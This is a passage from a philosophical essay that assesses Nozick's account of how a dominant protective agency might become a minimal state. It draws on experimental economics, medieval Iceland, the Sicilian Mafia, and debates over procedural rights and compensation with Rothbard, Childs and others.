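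Without the authority, the theory predicted seven predators out of ten, with the producers spending 70% of their time on defence. An authority could do much better by requiring 80%, because this small increase would make stealing less profitable than producing. Under the payoff formula, a lone predator among nine producers would get about $0.93 a round at 80%, compared with $1.20 if he produced. At 70%, he would get about $2.26 by stealing and $1.80 by producing.

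The students behaved much as the theory predicted. In the last ten rounds without an authority, slightly more than seven in ten were predators on average. In one session, everyone became a predator in two rounds, and nobody produced anything. With an authority, the average number of predators in the last ten rounds fell to 0.57, and average earnings over the whole experiment were $34.95 instead of $28.60. All three authorities sometimes tried going down to 70%, hoping that everyone would keep producing, and each time theft came back, usually with between four and eight predators.

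So people can gain a good deal from a common decision about defence that binds everyone. But Duffy and Kim appointed the authority in their experiment, so they could not observe how one arises. Such an authority also need not be a state, because they define government broadly enough to include a loose confederation of producers that makes and enforces joint decisions about its defence. One of Nozick's protective agencies would fit that definition.

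However, an agency would need each client's agreement, while this authority imposed its decision on every producer. Duffy and Kim liken the decision to setting a tax rate, which is what Rothbard objected to. Unlike most real protectors, their authority also had no way to enrich itself at the producers' expense.

### Medieval Iceland

From about 930 to 1264, Iceland had laws and courts but no king, and nobody whose job was to enforce verdicts. A man who won his case had to carry out the judgment himself or find someone to help him. Usually he turned to his chieftain (*goði*), who appointed judges and backed his followers in their disputes. A farmer could switch chieftains by declaring it before witnesses, and a chieftain who attracted too few followers might have to give up or sell his position. The historian Byock (2022) describes leadership there as a kind of market in which candidates competed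 for supporters.

Friedman made this society famous among libertarians with a 1979 essay. He saw chieftains as something close to competing protection firms, and he stressed that a victim too weak to enforce a claim could transfer it to someone stronger, which is an answer to Locke's complaint that the weak get no justice without a government. Friedman also estimated that even during the civil war at the end of the period, Icelanders killed one another at about the US murder rate when he wrote.

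Gogłoza (2018), in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, agrees that this account describes the formal institutions fairly well but thinks it leaves out most of the people. Around 1100 there were 4,560 farmers with full rights in a population of perhaps 60,000. Only a farmer with enough property could choose a chieftain, and his household came under the same chieftain. He needed special permission to choose one outside his own quarter of the country. Adults without land had to attach themselves to a household for a year at a time, and anyone able to work who did not do so could be outlawed. Slavery lasted at least until the middle of the eleventh century, and debt bondage lasted much longer.

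Historians disagree about how free the farmers were. Orri Vésteinsson holds that there were about 2,500 leased farms in the twelfth century and that the tenants depended so heavily on their landlords that their political freedom was only technical. Jón Viðar Sigurðsson puts tenants at no more than a quarter of farmers as late as the thirteenth century and thinks they were fairly independent. If Vésteinsson is right, rather few farmers could really choose among chieftains.

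The market also had a limited number of sellers. According to *Constitution and Law*, an account of Iceland's early government, Iceland had 39 chieftaincies from about 965, and 12 more with less influence from 1005. Icelanders treated a chieftaincy much like private property. Its owner could sell it, give it away or leave it to his heirs without asking his followers, and one man could own several. Families began to collect them, and by the early thirteenth century about half a dozen held nearly all of them. These families fought a long civil war in which the courts lost most of their force. King Hákon of Norway made some of the leading chieftains his men, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted his rule. New law codes followed in 1271 and 1281. *The role of arbitration*, a study of how Icelanders settled disputes, reports that private arbitration, until then their most important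 method, declined under the new system.

Friedman blamed the collapse on growing concentrations of wealth and on the foreign idea of kingship, which gave chieftains something new to fight over. The libertarian philosopher Roderick Long put more weight on the tithe, a compulsory church tax introduced around 1097. Much of it went to church owners, who were often chieftains and so gained an income that did not depend on keeping their followers happy. Long may be right that this tax ruined the market, but somebody already had to be strong enough to collect it.

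Iceland partly supports Nozick's claim about dominance, because many protectors did become few. But this took more than two centuries, a long time for a process he describes as a spiral. Farmers leaving weak chieftains for strong ones can explain only part of this consolidation, since a chieftaincy could change hands without the farmers having any say. No Icelandic family ever ruled the whole island, and the power that finally did was foreign. Because the law fixed the number of chieftaincies, we also cannot tell whether new competitors would have slowed the process.

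Iceland is better evidence that a common court depends on a balance of strength. The shared courts Icelanders had from the beginning worked tolerably well among dozens of chieftains but badly among six families, each of which could hope to beat the others.

Iceland is nearly useless as a test of whether dominance can arise without violating rights. Slavery, blood feuds and civil war violated people's rights there all along, and nobody can know what would have happened without those violations.

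### The Sicilian Mafia

Sicily is a less flattering example of private protection. The sociologist Diego Gambetta argued in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993) that the Mafia is best understood as an industry that sells protection, and that many of its customers want what it sells. He traced it to the nineteenth century, when feudalism had ended, land was changing hands, and few Sicilians trusted the state or one another to honour a bargain. In one of his examples, a cattle breeder explains that he and the butcher each expect the other to cheat, so they both pay a third man to guarantee the sale.

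This is close to the service that Nozick's agencies offer. But Gambetta noticed that the guarantor has a reason to preserve distrust. If the breeder and the butcher came to trust each other, they would stop paying him. So he benefits when people without his protection are sometimes cheated, and he may arrange for this to happen. He can also sell clients protection against honest competitors by frightening those competitors out of the trade.

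The Mafia remained many separate "families", each with its own territory, instead of becoming a single firm. From the late 1950s the leading families had a commission to settle disputes between them. This resembles Nozick's separate territories, with a common court added later. Sicily also suggests how the borders that puzzled Davidson could arise, since a protector willing to use force against rivals can stop them from opening a branch next door. But the commission did not keep the peace for long, and the families fought major wars in the early 1960s and the early 1980s.

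This evidence supports only limited conclusions. Gambetta relied heavily on the confessions of mafiosi, who had reason to describe extortion as a service. The Mafia also operates illegally inside a state, so it cannot advertise openly or take a customer to court, and the police may arrest its members at any time. Without these constraints, a lawful agency might grow larger and behave better.

Rogers and colleagues cite the economist Harold Demsetz for the view that selling protection and extorting money hardly differ economically, because the costs and revenues are the same. For Nozick the difference is crucial, because a man who sells safety from his own thugs violates his customers' rights. A protective agency therefore can't use the Mafia's usual methods if it is to arise without violating rights. But it can profit from dangers it didn't create. Under Nozick's rules, the agency may stand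 by while thieves rob people who have not paid, and each robbery it doesn't stop gives others a reason to sign up.

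## Forbidding others to enforce their own rights

Suppose that, despite these doubts, one agency has come to serve almost everyone in a territory. A few independents still enforce their own rights, and they sometimes want to punish one of the agency's clients. The agency now orders them to stop, although they have not agreed to anything.

In Nozick's account, the agency has only the rights that its clients could have exercised alone, and having more clients gives it no further rights. Even if so many people enforce their own rights that the total danger becomes intolerable, a majority may not choose who has to stop. The clients also cannot argue that independents must submit to the agency's rules because they benefit from the general order. Nozick imagined neighbours who take turns running a public address system, playing records and telling stories. He thought you would not be obliged to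 give up a day when your turn came, even if you had enjoyed listening from your window for months. The agency may therefore stop an independent from punishing a client only for a reason that would also let the client stop him.

Nozick thought that fear could justify some bans, because an independent who often punishes people recklessly frightens everyone. But he admitted that someone who did so once in ten years would frighten almost nobody. Roark (2007), in *Nozick's Failed Defense of the Just State*, denies that fear is ever enough. He imagines a psychic with a good record who announces that an innocent man called Tom is a demon. People are reasonably terrified, but Tom owes them nothing. To find a ground that would also cover people who rarely punish anyone, Nozick turned to the methods people use to establish guilt.

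### What counts as a reliable method

On Nozick's view, a person may resist anyone who tries to punish him by an unreliable or unfair method, and he may hire an agency to resist for him. Deciding which methods are reliable is harder. He can hardly have a right to the method least likely to convict the innocent, because any method can be made safer for them. Suppose a court added a roulette wheel that freed nine out of ten of the people it convicted. The innocent would face a tenth of the earlier risk of punishment, but so would the guilty, and a second wheel would cut the risk again.

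A sensible person would weigh the risk of wrongful punishment against the risk of crime. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, strict courts wrongly punish 1 person each year and criminals harm 200. Looser courts wrongly punish 5 but deter more crime, so criminals harm 190. Someone who thinks the two misfortunes equally bad will prefer the looser courts, because their total is 195 rather than 201. Someone who thinks wrongful punishment three times as bad will prefer the strict courts, because their weighted total is 203 rather than 205. Neither person is unreasonable, and Nozick doubted that the law of nature could settle the matter. He concluded that people must tolerate methods fairly close to their own and may forbid only much riskier ones.

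He also thought that people have a right to be shown that a method is reliable. Until someone facing punishment has enough information to judge the method, he may resist it, even if it is excellent. If he examines it and finds it acceptable, he may not punish people for using it, but he may still resist their verdict if he is innocent.

The agency may not punish people merely for using a method that it has not approved in advance. No individual has such a right, since a criminal could then refuse to approve any method and punish anyone who tried to punish him. But the agency may publish a list of the methods it trusts. Nozick remarked that only a brave person would use a method that was not on the list, so in practice it works much like a requirement of approval.

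### Two routes to the ban

In an invented case, Carla, a client of the agency, steals a cow from her neighbour Dan, an independent who identifies thieves by reading tea leaves. Dan concludes from the leaves that Carla is the thief and locks her in his barn for a month, which happens to be a fair penalty. The agency later investigates properly and finds that she stole the cow. May it punish Dan for locking her up?

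The agency may act against Dan if Carla has a procedural right, meaning a right not to be punished until a reliable method has established her guilt. In that case Dan violated her right, and she has authorised the agency to enforce it. But Nozick was not sure that guilty people have procedural rights. He asked what a guilty person would be defending himself against: "Too high a probability of a punishment he deserves?" If Carla has no such right, she cannot transfer one to her agency.

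If Carla had called for help before Dan reached her, the agency could have acted without settling this question, because it would not yet have known whether she was guilty. Nozick thought it could hold Dan off while it investigated, but would then have to let him punish her if it found she was the thief. It would owe Dan compensation for the delay, which it could recover from Carla if she had lied. This does not explain how the agency could punish Dan afterwards, once everyone knows she was the thief.

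Nozick proposed what he called an epistemic principle, one concerned with what a person knows. Suppose someone knows that an act would violate another person's rights unless a certain condition holds. He may do it only if he has ascertained, from the best feasible position for finding out, that the condition holds. Nozick added that anyone may punish a person who breaks this rule, as long as they have established the breach just as carefully.

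Dan knew that locking Carla up would violate her rights unless she was a thief, and he could not find out from tea leaves whether she was one. So he did something he was not permitted to do, even though he violated none of her rights. Nozick compared such a person to someone who plays Russian roulette on another and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber. The agency can find out how Dan reached his verdict, so it may punish him even though Carla was guilty. On this second route, its power to punish him comes from everyone's right to punish people who break the rule, not from Carla.

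Nozick did not choose between the two routes. He thought it enough that the agency could punish Dan on either.

### Whether Dan's act gives anyone a right to punish him

Eric Mack's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a gap in the second route. Many acts are wrong, such as being ungrateful to one's parents, yet nobody may forcibly prevent or punish them. If Dan acted wrongly only in this sense, it does not follow that the agency may punish him. If Nozick meant that Dan's act was impermissible in the stronger sense of violating a right, he assumed what he set out to show.

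The best reply to Mack's objection builds on the comparison with Russian roulette. When Dan read his tea leaves, resolved to lock up whoever they picked out, he put every innocent person in the village at risk. Some of them were clients, so the agency can say that it is punishing him for endangering them. This is a good reply if Dan was choosing among the whole village. If he already suspected Carla and read the leaves only to decide whether she was guilty, he endangered no innocent person. The agency could still say that punishing him would make him more careful next time, but Nozick denied that people may inflict whatever punishment would help to deter. In that version of the case, Mack's objection succeeds, and the agency may punish Dan only if guilty people have procedural rights after all.

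People may have a moral right to a trial that does not depend on any institution. Adams, in *Grounding Procedural Rights*, describes a woman, Mary, who commits a crime and is punished without a trial. Most people would say that this wrongs her, and Adams thinks such a right is the most direct explanation. The example is persuasive, but our reaction to it may come partly from living in countries where courts are available to everyone. It is less clear what Mary could demand in a place with no courts.

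Rothbard, in the chapter that Mises Daily reprinted, denied that procedural rights exist. He argued that a genuine right requires only that others leave its holder alone, whereas a right to a careful procedure requires skilled people to provide it. But Carla's right, if she has one, only forbids others to punish her without good evidence, so Dan can respect it by doing nothing.

Rothbard's other point is stronger. He held that a criminal has no right to defend what he has stolen, and Roark similarly argues that someone who owes restitution may not resist it because his victim used an unreliable method. If Dan had followed the tea leaves to Carla's field and led his own cow home, she would seem to have no complaint. Nozick largely agreed. He would let the matter rest if an unreliable enforcer took fair compensation from a guilty person and frightened no one. Locking Carla in a barn is different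 because it doesn't recover a cow, and Dan claims the authority to make her suffer for what she did. A right against careless punishment is more plausible than a right against careless recovery of property, so the agency's ban has a firmer basis if it covers only careless punishment.

Nozick could not avoid these difficulties by saying that private enforcement is always illegitimate. As Paul (1977) notes in *Nozick, Anarchism and Procedural Rights*, Nozick had conceded to the anarchists that a belief in natural rights is consistent with having no government. So Dan has rights of enforcement too. Barnett (1977), in *Whither anarchy?*, insisted that people lose a right only by consenting to give it up, and independents have not consented. Mack told Warren that this begs the question, because Nozick denies that the ban violates a right. Mack is correct about Dan, who can hardly have a right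 to imprison people based on tea leaves. Barnett's point is stronger when an independent has good evidence and the agency stops him anyway.

### The victim who knows who did it

Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, gives an example of this. A neighbour rapes a man in the man's own kitchen, in broad daylight. The victim sees him clearly, but the attacker is careful to leave no physical evidence. At least on Locke's view of the right to punish, the victim needs no further proof before he may punish his attacker. He fully satisfies the epistemic principle, since nobody could be in a better position to know. But if the attacker belongs to a protective agency, the agency will want evidence because it did not witness the attack, and the victim can offer only his word.

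Varden argues that no wrongdoer in a state of nature has a right that his victim convince a third party of his guilt before punishing him. If individuals have no such right, their agencies have none either, since otherwise a criminal could make himself harder to punish by signing a contract with an agency.

An agency might answer that it can't tell an honest victim from a liar, and that Nozick's right to be shown entitles its client to more than an accuser's word. But the epistemic principle also applies to the agency. Forcibly stopping the victim violates his right to punish unless his grounds are inadequate, and the agency hasn't ascertained that they are. By itself, the principle therefore requires the agency to leave him alone, just as it requires a stranger without evidence to leave the accused alone.

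A short delay usually does much less harm than a wrongful punishment, and the agency can pay the victim for the delay. That seems enough to justify holding him off during an honest investigation. It does not justify punishing him if he retaliated against his attacker before the agency intervened, or protecting the attacker permanently if the investigation is inconclusive. Such protection would deny the victim something he was entitled to, even if the agency acted in good faith. Nozick's argument works best as a defence of stopping people to check their evidence, which is a much narrower power than the power to punish that he claimed for the agency.

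### Outlaws, risky independents and reliable agencies

What the agency may do also depends on which outside enforcer it is dealing with. Mack sorts these enforcers by how dangerous they are to the agency's clients.

Outlaws set out to violate people's rights, help others to do so, or are so reckless that they might as well intend it. The agency, like anyone else, may suppress them and owes them nothing for doing so.

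Risky independents, such as Dan, want to punish only the guilty, but their methods carry a much higher risk of punishing innocent people than the agency's do. Nozick held that the agency may forbid them to use these methods on its clients, provided that it compensates the independents for any disadvantage the ban causes them.

The agency may also face enforcers whose methods it knows are about as reliable as its own. It must leave them alone, even when they punish one of its clients, because it could not honestly claim that its clients have a right against methods no worse than its own. Mack adds that the agency may know these enforcers to be well behaved only because it monitors them.

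Some readers take Nozick to have allowed a broader ban on all private enforcement against clients. Varden finds this reading indefensible, because the agency would take away a careful person's right on the ground that somebody else is careless. Roark makes the same point with an imaginary society in which light-skinned people misenforce their rights 70 per cent of the time and dark-skinned people only 2 per cent. If the dark-skinned people ran the dominant agency and forbade every light-skinned person to enforce his rights, they would still wrong the careful ones. Nozick's text supports the narrower ban, since he wrote that the prohibition applies only to people who use unreliable or unfair procedures. The agency therefore has to examine each independent's method and may not ban independents as a class.

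### Whether a ban based on risk has any limit

Rothbard thought that the reasoning behind even a ban on risky enforcers would justify far too much. Once people may use force against someone who has not yet attacked anybody, he argued, there is no stopping point short of a totalitarian state. He asked why, on the same reasoning, a government should not lock up all black teenage boys because their group has a high crime rate, or ban alcohol because drunk people commit more crimes. In his view, people may use force only against an overt act of aggression. Following Roy Childs, he added that people can measure risk only in special cases such as lotteries and roulette wheels, so Nozick cannot say how much risk is too much. In a similar example from Roark, scientists calculate that a young man called Luke is more than 90 per cent likely to commit a serious violation. Roark thinks it would still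 be unjust to lock Luke up before he had done anything.

Warren thinks Nozick's best reply is that everyone acts on probabilities. A robber's gun might be a toy or unloaded, but you may defend yourself before you find out. On this view, Rothbard and Nozick disagree only about how much risk people must put up with. Warren rejects this reply, first because Nozick lets the agency stop people when it knows too little about their methods, as well as when it knows the methods are dangerous. Second, Warren argues that beginning an attack differs in kind from merely making one more likely. An armed man breaking into your house has begun an attack, but known robbers meeting for pizza have not.

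Warren's distinction helps Nozick here. Dan, coming up Carla's path with a rope, is about to use force on a particular person, unlike the robbers at their pizza, and the only open question is whether she deserves it. Someone who accepts force only against overt acts can still agree that Carla's protectors may block Dan until he shows them some evidence. This also greatly weakens Warren's complaint about unknown risks, because it is reasonable to ask people who are about to use force to explain themselves. But letting Carla's protectors block Dan doesn't permit anyone to imprison Luke or ban alcohol.

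So Rothbard's objection fails against a ban that takes effect when an independent moves against a client, though it succeeds against an agency that disarms independents in advance because they might someday punish somebody carelessly. It is also a serious problem for Nozick's general rule about risk, which covers people who are not about to use force on anyone, such as an epileptic who wants to drive. But drawing the line at overt acts creates other problems. Warren admits that his alternative would not obviously allow anyone to stop drunk drivers or dangerous scientific experiments.

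### How the agency comes to hold a monopoly

So far, the agency has claimed no right that independents lack. Nozick held that a *de facto* monopoly still follows from the nature of the right to resist unreliable methods.

The right to stop wrongful punishment includes a right to stop other people from exercising it wrongly, so everyone can't always exercise it at the same time, as they can the right to walk in a forest. When two people distrust each other's methods, each can claim to be preventing a wrongful punishment, and the stronger will get his way. Once one agency is stronger than everybody else, it alone can act on its own opinion of other people's methods without their agreement. Its monopoly comes from this strength, since no one has granted it an exclusive right.

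The monopoly also helps the agency keep its customers. Smaller agencies may still compete for them, but only the dominant one can guarantee that nobody will use a method it considers unsuitable on its clients.

The prohibition does not extend to disputes between two independents. Nozick said that the agency has no business interfering if both are satisfied with the procedure. It may step in only to help an unwilling victim, as anyone else may. Rothbard later asked by what right the agency could outlaw peaceful arbitration among people who are not its clients, but Nozick's account does not allow it to do so.

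### The agency as judge of its own methods

Nozick said that people may resist methods that *are* unreliable, but the agency will stop the methods that it *considers* unreliable, including some that are reliable. He acknowledged the difference, and even expected that the agency would tend to distrust its own procedures when other people used them. Warren points out that the process Nozick describes would stall if the agency had to wait until everyone agreed which methods were really risky.

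Childs, whom Rothbard quotes, worried that an agency without serious competitors has good reason to become less careful in its trials, since careful trials are expensive and the agency alone judges whether its standards have slipped. Varden adds that when a weak outsider accuses a client, the client's own protector chooses the rules of evidence and then decides whether the outsider has met them. Locke had complained that people in a state of nature judge their own cases. The dominant agency does this on behalf of nearly the whole population, and nobody can overrule it.

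Nozick could reply that independents also judge their own cases, often with less care, and that he never promised them equal power. The agency claims only the right to act correctly, which everybody has. If it stops an independent whose method was reliable, it violates his rights, just as he would violate the rights of an innocent client he punished. This is a good answer to the charge that the agency claims a privilege. It also preserves the possibility that an agency could become dominant without violating anyone's rights, since it might judge every method correctly. But it gives an independent little reason to expect the agency to do so, and no remedy when the agency is wrong.

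Sometimes there may be no correct judgement for the agency to reach. The strict and looser courts in the earlier example were both reasonable, so people had to tolerate both, but somebody still has to decide how loose a court can be before it becomes intolerable. Nozick admitted that two sincere groups might each think the other's methods very dangerous and reject every procedure for settling the disagreement. If that happens, the stronger group prevails whether or not it is right.

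Varden thinks this indeterminacy could give Nozick a better answer to the anarchist. If several methods are reasonable, anyone who enforces one imposes his choice on others, and only a public authority that acts for everyone can avoid this. But this answer gives up Nozick's starting point, the individual's natural right to enforce his own rights. It also counts against the dominant agency, a private business that acts for its customers.

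The agency's monopoly depends partly on how fair it is. Childs imagined a rival that copies the dominant agency's procedures and invites it to watch the trials. A fair-minded agency would have to let this rival, and any number of others like it, punish the agency's own clients, so several bodies would soon be using force lawfully. Nozick could answer that the dominant agency would still decide which rivals were reliable enough, much as a state remains a state when it licenses private guards. That answer is reasonable while the agency is much stronger than its rivals. But the rivals have the same right to inspect its trials and to resist its methods if they find them careless. If they grow strong enough to enforce that right, the agency loses its monopoly even though nobody's rights have changed.

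## Compensating those who are forbidden

The ban turns the dominant agency into an ultraminimal state and leaves independents worse off. While Dan, the man with the tea leaves, was free to lock people in his barn, his neighbours had some reason to leave his cows alone. Once the agency stops him from punishing its clients, they can rob him with little to fear. According to Nozick, Dan is owed compensation, and paying it is supposed to produce the minimal state. Nozick derived this debt from a more general account of when people may interfere with others without asking, as long as they compensate them.

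### When payment can replace consent

Lawyers distinguish property rules from liability rules. If a property rule protects my car, you may take it only if I agree, and I may ask any price. Under a liability rule, you may take it without asking if you compensate me. Nozick called compensation "full" if it leaves the owner no worse off than he would have been without the taking, assuming he takes sensible steps to limit his loss. You would owe me for my bus fares, but not for the job I lost because I refused to take a bus.

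Most people expect their rights to work like property rules, and the early chapters of Nozick's book support that expectation. In the fourth chapter, however, he asks why anyone should forbid an act if the person who does it will compensate his victims. Eric Mack, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reads him as assuming that a right is, in itself, only a liability-rule claim. Consent becomes necessary when compensation is inadequate. Some injuries, such as death, cannot be compensated. For other injuries, Nozick's main reasons for requiring consent were fear and the difficulty of setting a fair price.

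Nozick imagined a man who hears that somebody slipped outside a house, broke an arm and won $2,000. The man may well think the money worth the injury. But if a stranger warns him that he may break the man's arm next month, and will pay him $2,000 if he does, the man will spend the month afraid. Even if the stranger pays his victim for both the broken arm and the fear, nobody pays the other people who were afraid but never harmed. Society may therefore forbid assault even when the attacker would compensate the victim. A similar warning about the man's car would not frighten him in this way, so fear does not explain why people may forbid others to take cars.

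The problem of price arises in more cases. Suppose you would pay up to 50 to use my field for a day, and I would accept anything above 20. If you may use it without asking and pay me full compensation, you pay 20 and keep the entire gain of 30. Nobody has a good theory of how we should divide the 30, but there is no reason you should get all of it. Nozick thought bargaining was the best way to find the right price, so you have to ask me first.

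Sometimes a person can't get consent before doing something that affects someone else. He may cause an accident, or not know whom his act will affect, or need permission from a man who has taken a vow of silence in a monastery. Nozick was willing to allow some of these acts if people don't fear them, the benefits are large, and the victims receive compensation, provided the obstacle is something other than the victim's refusal to agree. He admitted that he had no precise rule for how large the benefits must be.

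### The epileptic driver

The agency's ban is harder to fit into this scheme, because it stops people from doing things that might be harmless. Nozick's example is an epileptic who wants to drive. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but his neighbours cannot know that in advance. If they forbid him to drive in a society that depends on cars, they gain some safety and he loses a large part of ordinary life. Nozick thought they may forbid it but must then compensate him for the loss.

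He generalised this into the principle of compensation. People who make themselves safer by forbidding acts that only might harm others must make up for the disadvantages the ban imposes. The principle also discourages unnecessary bans. If the neighbours value their extra safety less than the driver values what he loses, they will not want to pay him enough and will have to let him drive.

Those who forbid someone to drive owe him only the extra cost of taking taxis instead of running a car. If taxis cost him $11,000 a year and a car would have cost $8,000, they owe him $3,000. Roark explains the principle with a slightly different calculation, in which driving is worth $13,000 a year and costs $8,000, so the driver should receive $5,000. That is right if the driver has to stay at home. But if taxis at $11,000 serve him as well as a car, receiving $5,000 leaves him $2,000 better off than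 before the ban.

Nozick did not want the principle to cover every dangerous act. If I stop someone from playing Russian roulette on me, I owe him no compensation, and people who live near a factory need not pay its owner to give up a dangerous process. Nozick first tried to distinguish these cases from the epileptic's by saying that driving is an ordinary and important activity. But someone could describe Russian roulette as a way of having fun, which is also ordinary. So he asked instead whether the ban leaves a person at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation. A manufacturer who loses his most profitable process but has other ways to make money is not at a disadvantage in this sense. Nozick had no theory of disadvantage to settle harder cases, and he wrote that he was not completely comfortable using a principle he had not fully worked out.

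The neighbours might have a right to stop the epileptic from driving only if they pay him. Such a conditional right is coherent, and Nozick ​used it to answer the objection that they either have a right to stop him and owe him nothing, or have no such right and should leave him alone, a dilemma he called "too short". But the neighbours know who the epileptic is and could easily offer to pay him to stop driving, so Nozick still had to explain why they may stop him without first negotiating.

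Nozick answered that some exchanges are unproductive. Buying bread leaves me better off than if the baker did not exist, but if I pay a man not to endanger me, I am no better off than if he had never existed. Nozick compared this to blackmail. A writer who discovers someone's secret may charge that person for the royalties he loses by leaving it out of his book, but not whatever the person would pay out of fear. In the same way, the epileptic may be compensated for what he loses under the ban but may not demand a share of what his neighbours gain from it.

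Rothbard, in the chapter that Mises Daily reprinted, replied that either of two bidders at an auction would be better off if the other dropped dead, so on Nozick's reasoning each could forbid the other to bid. This misreads Nozick, who allowed people to forbid an act only if it threatens someone's rights, which a rival bid does not. That condition also affects how much a person is owed for giving up the act. Nozick accepted that if my neighbour sincerely wants to put up an ugly building, I have to pay him a price he accepts to stop him. The epileptic must settle for less only because his driving, unlike the building, might violate my rights.

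In his notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Mack points out that Nozick's statement of the principle refers to acts that might *harm* others, where one would expect acts that might violate their rights. Under the looser wording, people could pay compensation to suppress blackmail, and perhaps much else that violates no right. The agency does not need the looser wording, since it fears that independents will violate its clients' rights by punishing the innocent among them.

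### What the agency owes an independent

The principle requires the agency's clients to make up for Dan's lost ability to deter them. Nozick argued that protecting him is the cheapest way to do this. If it were cheaper to leave people unprotected and pay for their losses afterwards, people would pool their money in an insurance scheme instead of buying protection.

Dan does not necessarily get this protection free. Nozick's account of the payment amounts to a formula:

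payment = *P* − *C* − *A*

Here *P* is the price of the cheapest adequate policy, *C* is what Dan would have spent on enforcing his own rights, and *A* is what he can pay on top of that without being disadvantaged. If the policy costs 300 a year, Dan would have spent 80 on his own enforcement, and he can pay another 120 without being disadvantaged, the agency owes him 100. It can give him the 100 in cash or sell him the policy for 200.

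A poor independent who would have spent only time and effort, and who has no money to spare, gets the full 300. Nozick did not think the agency could tell such a person to earn the premium, because that would be a disadvantage too. A rich independent gets nothing, because he can buy a policy without hardship. If he chooses not to, he must live with the ban and the danger.

The protection is also narrower than people expect from a state. The agency owes Dan protection only against its own clients, since they are the only people it stops him from punishing. If another independent steals his cow, he must deal with the thief himself. So when Nozick says that the agency protects everyone in its territory, he means that it offers everyone protection against its clients at a price they can afford. Where nearly everyone is a client, this removes most of the danger. But under the usual conception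 of a state, the rich recluse and the victim of another independent would also be entitled to help.

Because of these limits, Nozick expected few people to leave the agency to collect the payment. Anyone who could afford a policy would get nothing by leaving. Those who qualified would lose their protection against other independents, and this loss would grow as more people left.

Nozick denied that the payments redistribute wealth, even though some clients pay for other people's protection. He thought that whether an arrangement is redistributive depends on the reasons for it. A court that makes a thief return stolen money moves wealth from one person to another, but nobody calls that redistribution, and he thought the same of clients who pay for a disadvantage they have imposed. He imagined an agency that sells two policies. The cheaper one covers theft and assault but not private punishment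 by independents. Its buyers forbid nobody to do anything, so they owe no compensation. The more expensive one also covers private punishment, and only its buyers contribute to the compensation. Nozick expected nearly everyone to choose the more expensive policy.

Nozick noticed that the same reasoning could extend to liability insurance. If people may forbid anyone without it from doing risky things, they must compensate those who cannot afford it, and the cheapest way to do so is to give them the insurance. He was surprised that a libertarian principle would then require something very like a public welfare scheme.

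### Whether the agency will pay

Nozick admitted that the agency might not provide the compensation it owes. By this stage nobody else is strong enough to force it to, and its clients would pay lower fees if it refused. It may have an incentive to comply that he did not mention, because an independent with no protection has little to lose by taking revenge in secret, and protecting a few such people might cost less than guarding every client against them. That would give the agency a reason to protect dangerous independents, but not weak ones.

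Rothbard reports an objection from R. L. Holmes that if every stage in Nozick's story is morally permissible, then the ultraminimal state is permissible, and it is hard to see how it could have a duty to become something else. But the ultraminimal state is permissible only while it is arranging to compensate the independents, just as a diner who has finished his meal and not yet paid has done nothing wrong, but wrongs the owner if he walks out. An agency that keeps the ban and never compensates the independents violates their rights.

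Roy Childs, whom Rothbard quotes in Mises Daily, argued that the payments would in any case ruin the agency. It would have to raise its fees to cover them. Some clients would then prefer other protectors, and the agency would have to compensate them too, which would raise fees again. In the end only "a few wealthy fanatics" would remain as customers.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults and each independent costs the agency 100 a year. Each client pays about 5 extra if there are 50 independents, 25 if there are 200, and 100 if there are 500. So the spiral is weak when there are few independents, and becomes dangerous only in a town where a large part of the population cannot comfortably afford protection. Under Nozick's formula, a client who could afford the extra 5 but leaves to avoid paying it gets no compensation, whereas Childs assumed that the agency must compensate everyone whom higher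 fees drive away.

### Childs's reverse sequence

Childs also described how the state might dissolve. He started with the rival that copies the agency's procedures and opens its trials to inspection. This rival charges less because it does not have to compensate independents or pay to monitor other agencies. To compete, the minimal state stops paying compensation and becomes an ultraminimal state again. The people it used to compensate join the rival, and more firms enter the market. As these competitors build good records, the old agency saves money by replacing monitoring with ordinary agreements. It is then only a dominant agency, and because it grew inefficient without competition, it soon becomes one among many. Childs concluded that the invisible hand leads from the state back to anarchy, and Rothbard endorsed this as a series of permissible steps.

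One of these steps is not permissible as Childs described it. If the agency stops paying compensation while still enforcing the ban, it violates the independents' rights under Nozick's own principle. The sequence is easily repaired if the agency lifts the ban when it stops paying, or if the independents join the rival before the payments stop. Once they have a reliable protector, the ban on tea leaves no longer puts them at a disadvantage, and the agency owes them nothing.

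The rival's lower price is a more serious problem. The principle of compensation applies to anyone who forbids risky enforcement, not just the largest firm. If the rival also protects its clients from people like Dan, those clients owe Dan their share of the compensation, and the rival has to charge for it. If it does not, it is selling something like Nozick's cheaper policy, which he expected few people to want. The rival saves the cost of monitoring other agencies, but this saving may be small, and the dominant agency might reasonably ask the rival to pay for its own inspection.

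Childs's sequence could still happen. A reliable rival might win customers through better service, and nothing in Nozick's account of rights allows the dominant agency to stop it. This weakens the claim that a state *would* arise and last, since the same people, acting within the same rights, might undo it. But it doesn't refute the claim that a state *could* arise without violating rights, because a state that arose that way could also be undone that way.

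### Whether compensation makes the ban permissible

Rothbard's main objection is that payment can never justify a violation of rights. In his example, he may not break into your house and smash the furniture just because he is ready to pay for it. He quotes Randy Barnett, who held that all violations of rights should be prohibited because "That's what right means." But Nozick would not allow anyone to smash the furniture either, since it is easy to ask the owner first. He also denied that a compensated ban violates the independents' rights. Rothbard's example therefore shows only that people usually need consent, which Nozick accepted.

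Rothbard also argued that no outsider can know how much compensation is enough. If someone slashes a painting that would have sold for $2,000, the owner may have valued it at far more, and he may lie if asked. This would be a serious problem if the agency had to restore each independent to the level of satisfaction he had before the ban, but Nozick's formula requires less. The price of a policy is public, and a court could estimate what an independent used to spend on locks and guards. Only the amount he can comfortably spare requires much judgement, and charities and tax offices routinely make similar estimates.

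The formula avoids Rothbard's problem by ignoring some of the losses he had in mind. Rothbard imagined a fervent anarchist whom no sum could compensate for the arrival of the state. Roark describes a man who prizes self-sufficiency above everything and would despise himself if he let others enforce his rights. Roark thinks such a man's life might no longer be worth living under the ban. Nozick's formula gives this man nothing if he can afford a protection policy, and if he can't, it gives him the means to buy one, which is the thing he despises. Childs similarly complained that Nozick offers us the state as compensation for losing our freedom to choose another protector, and that we cannot refuse the offer. Strictly speaking, an independent may refuse the policy but not the ban.

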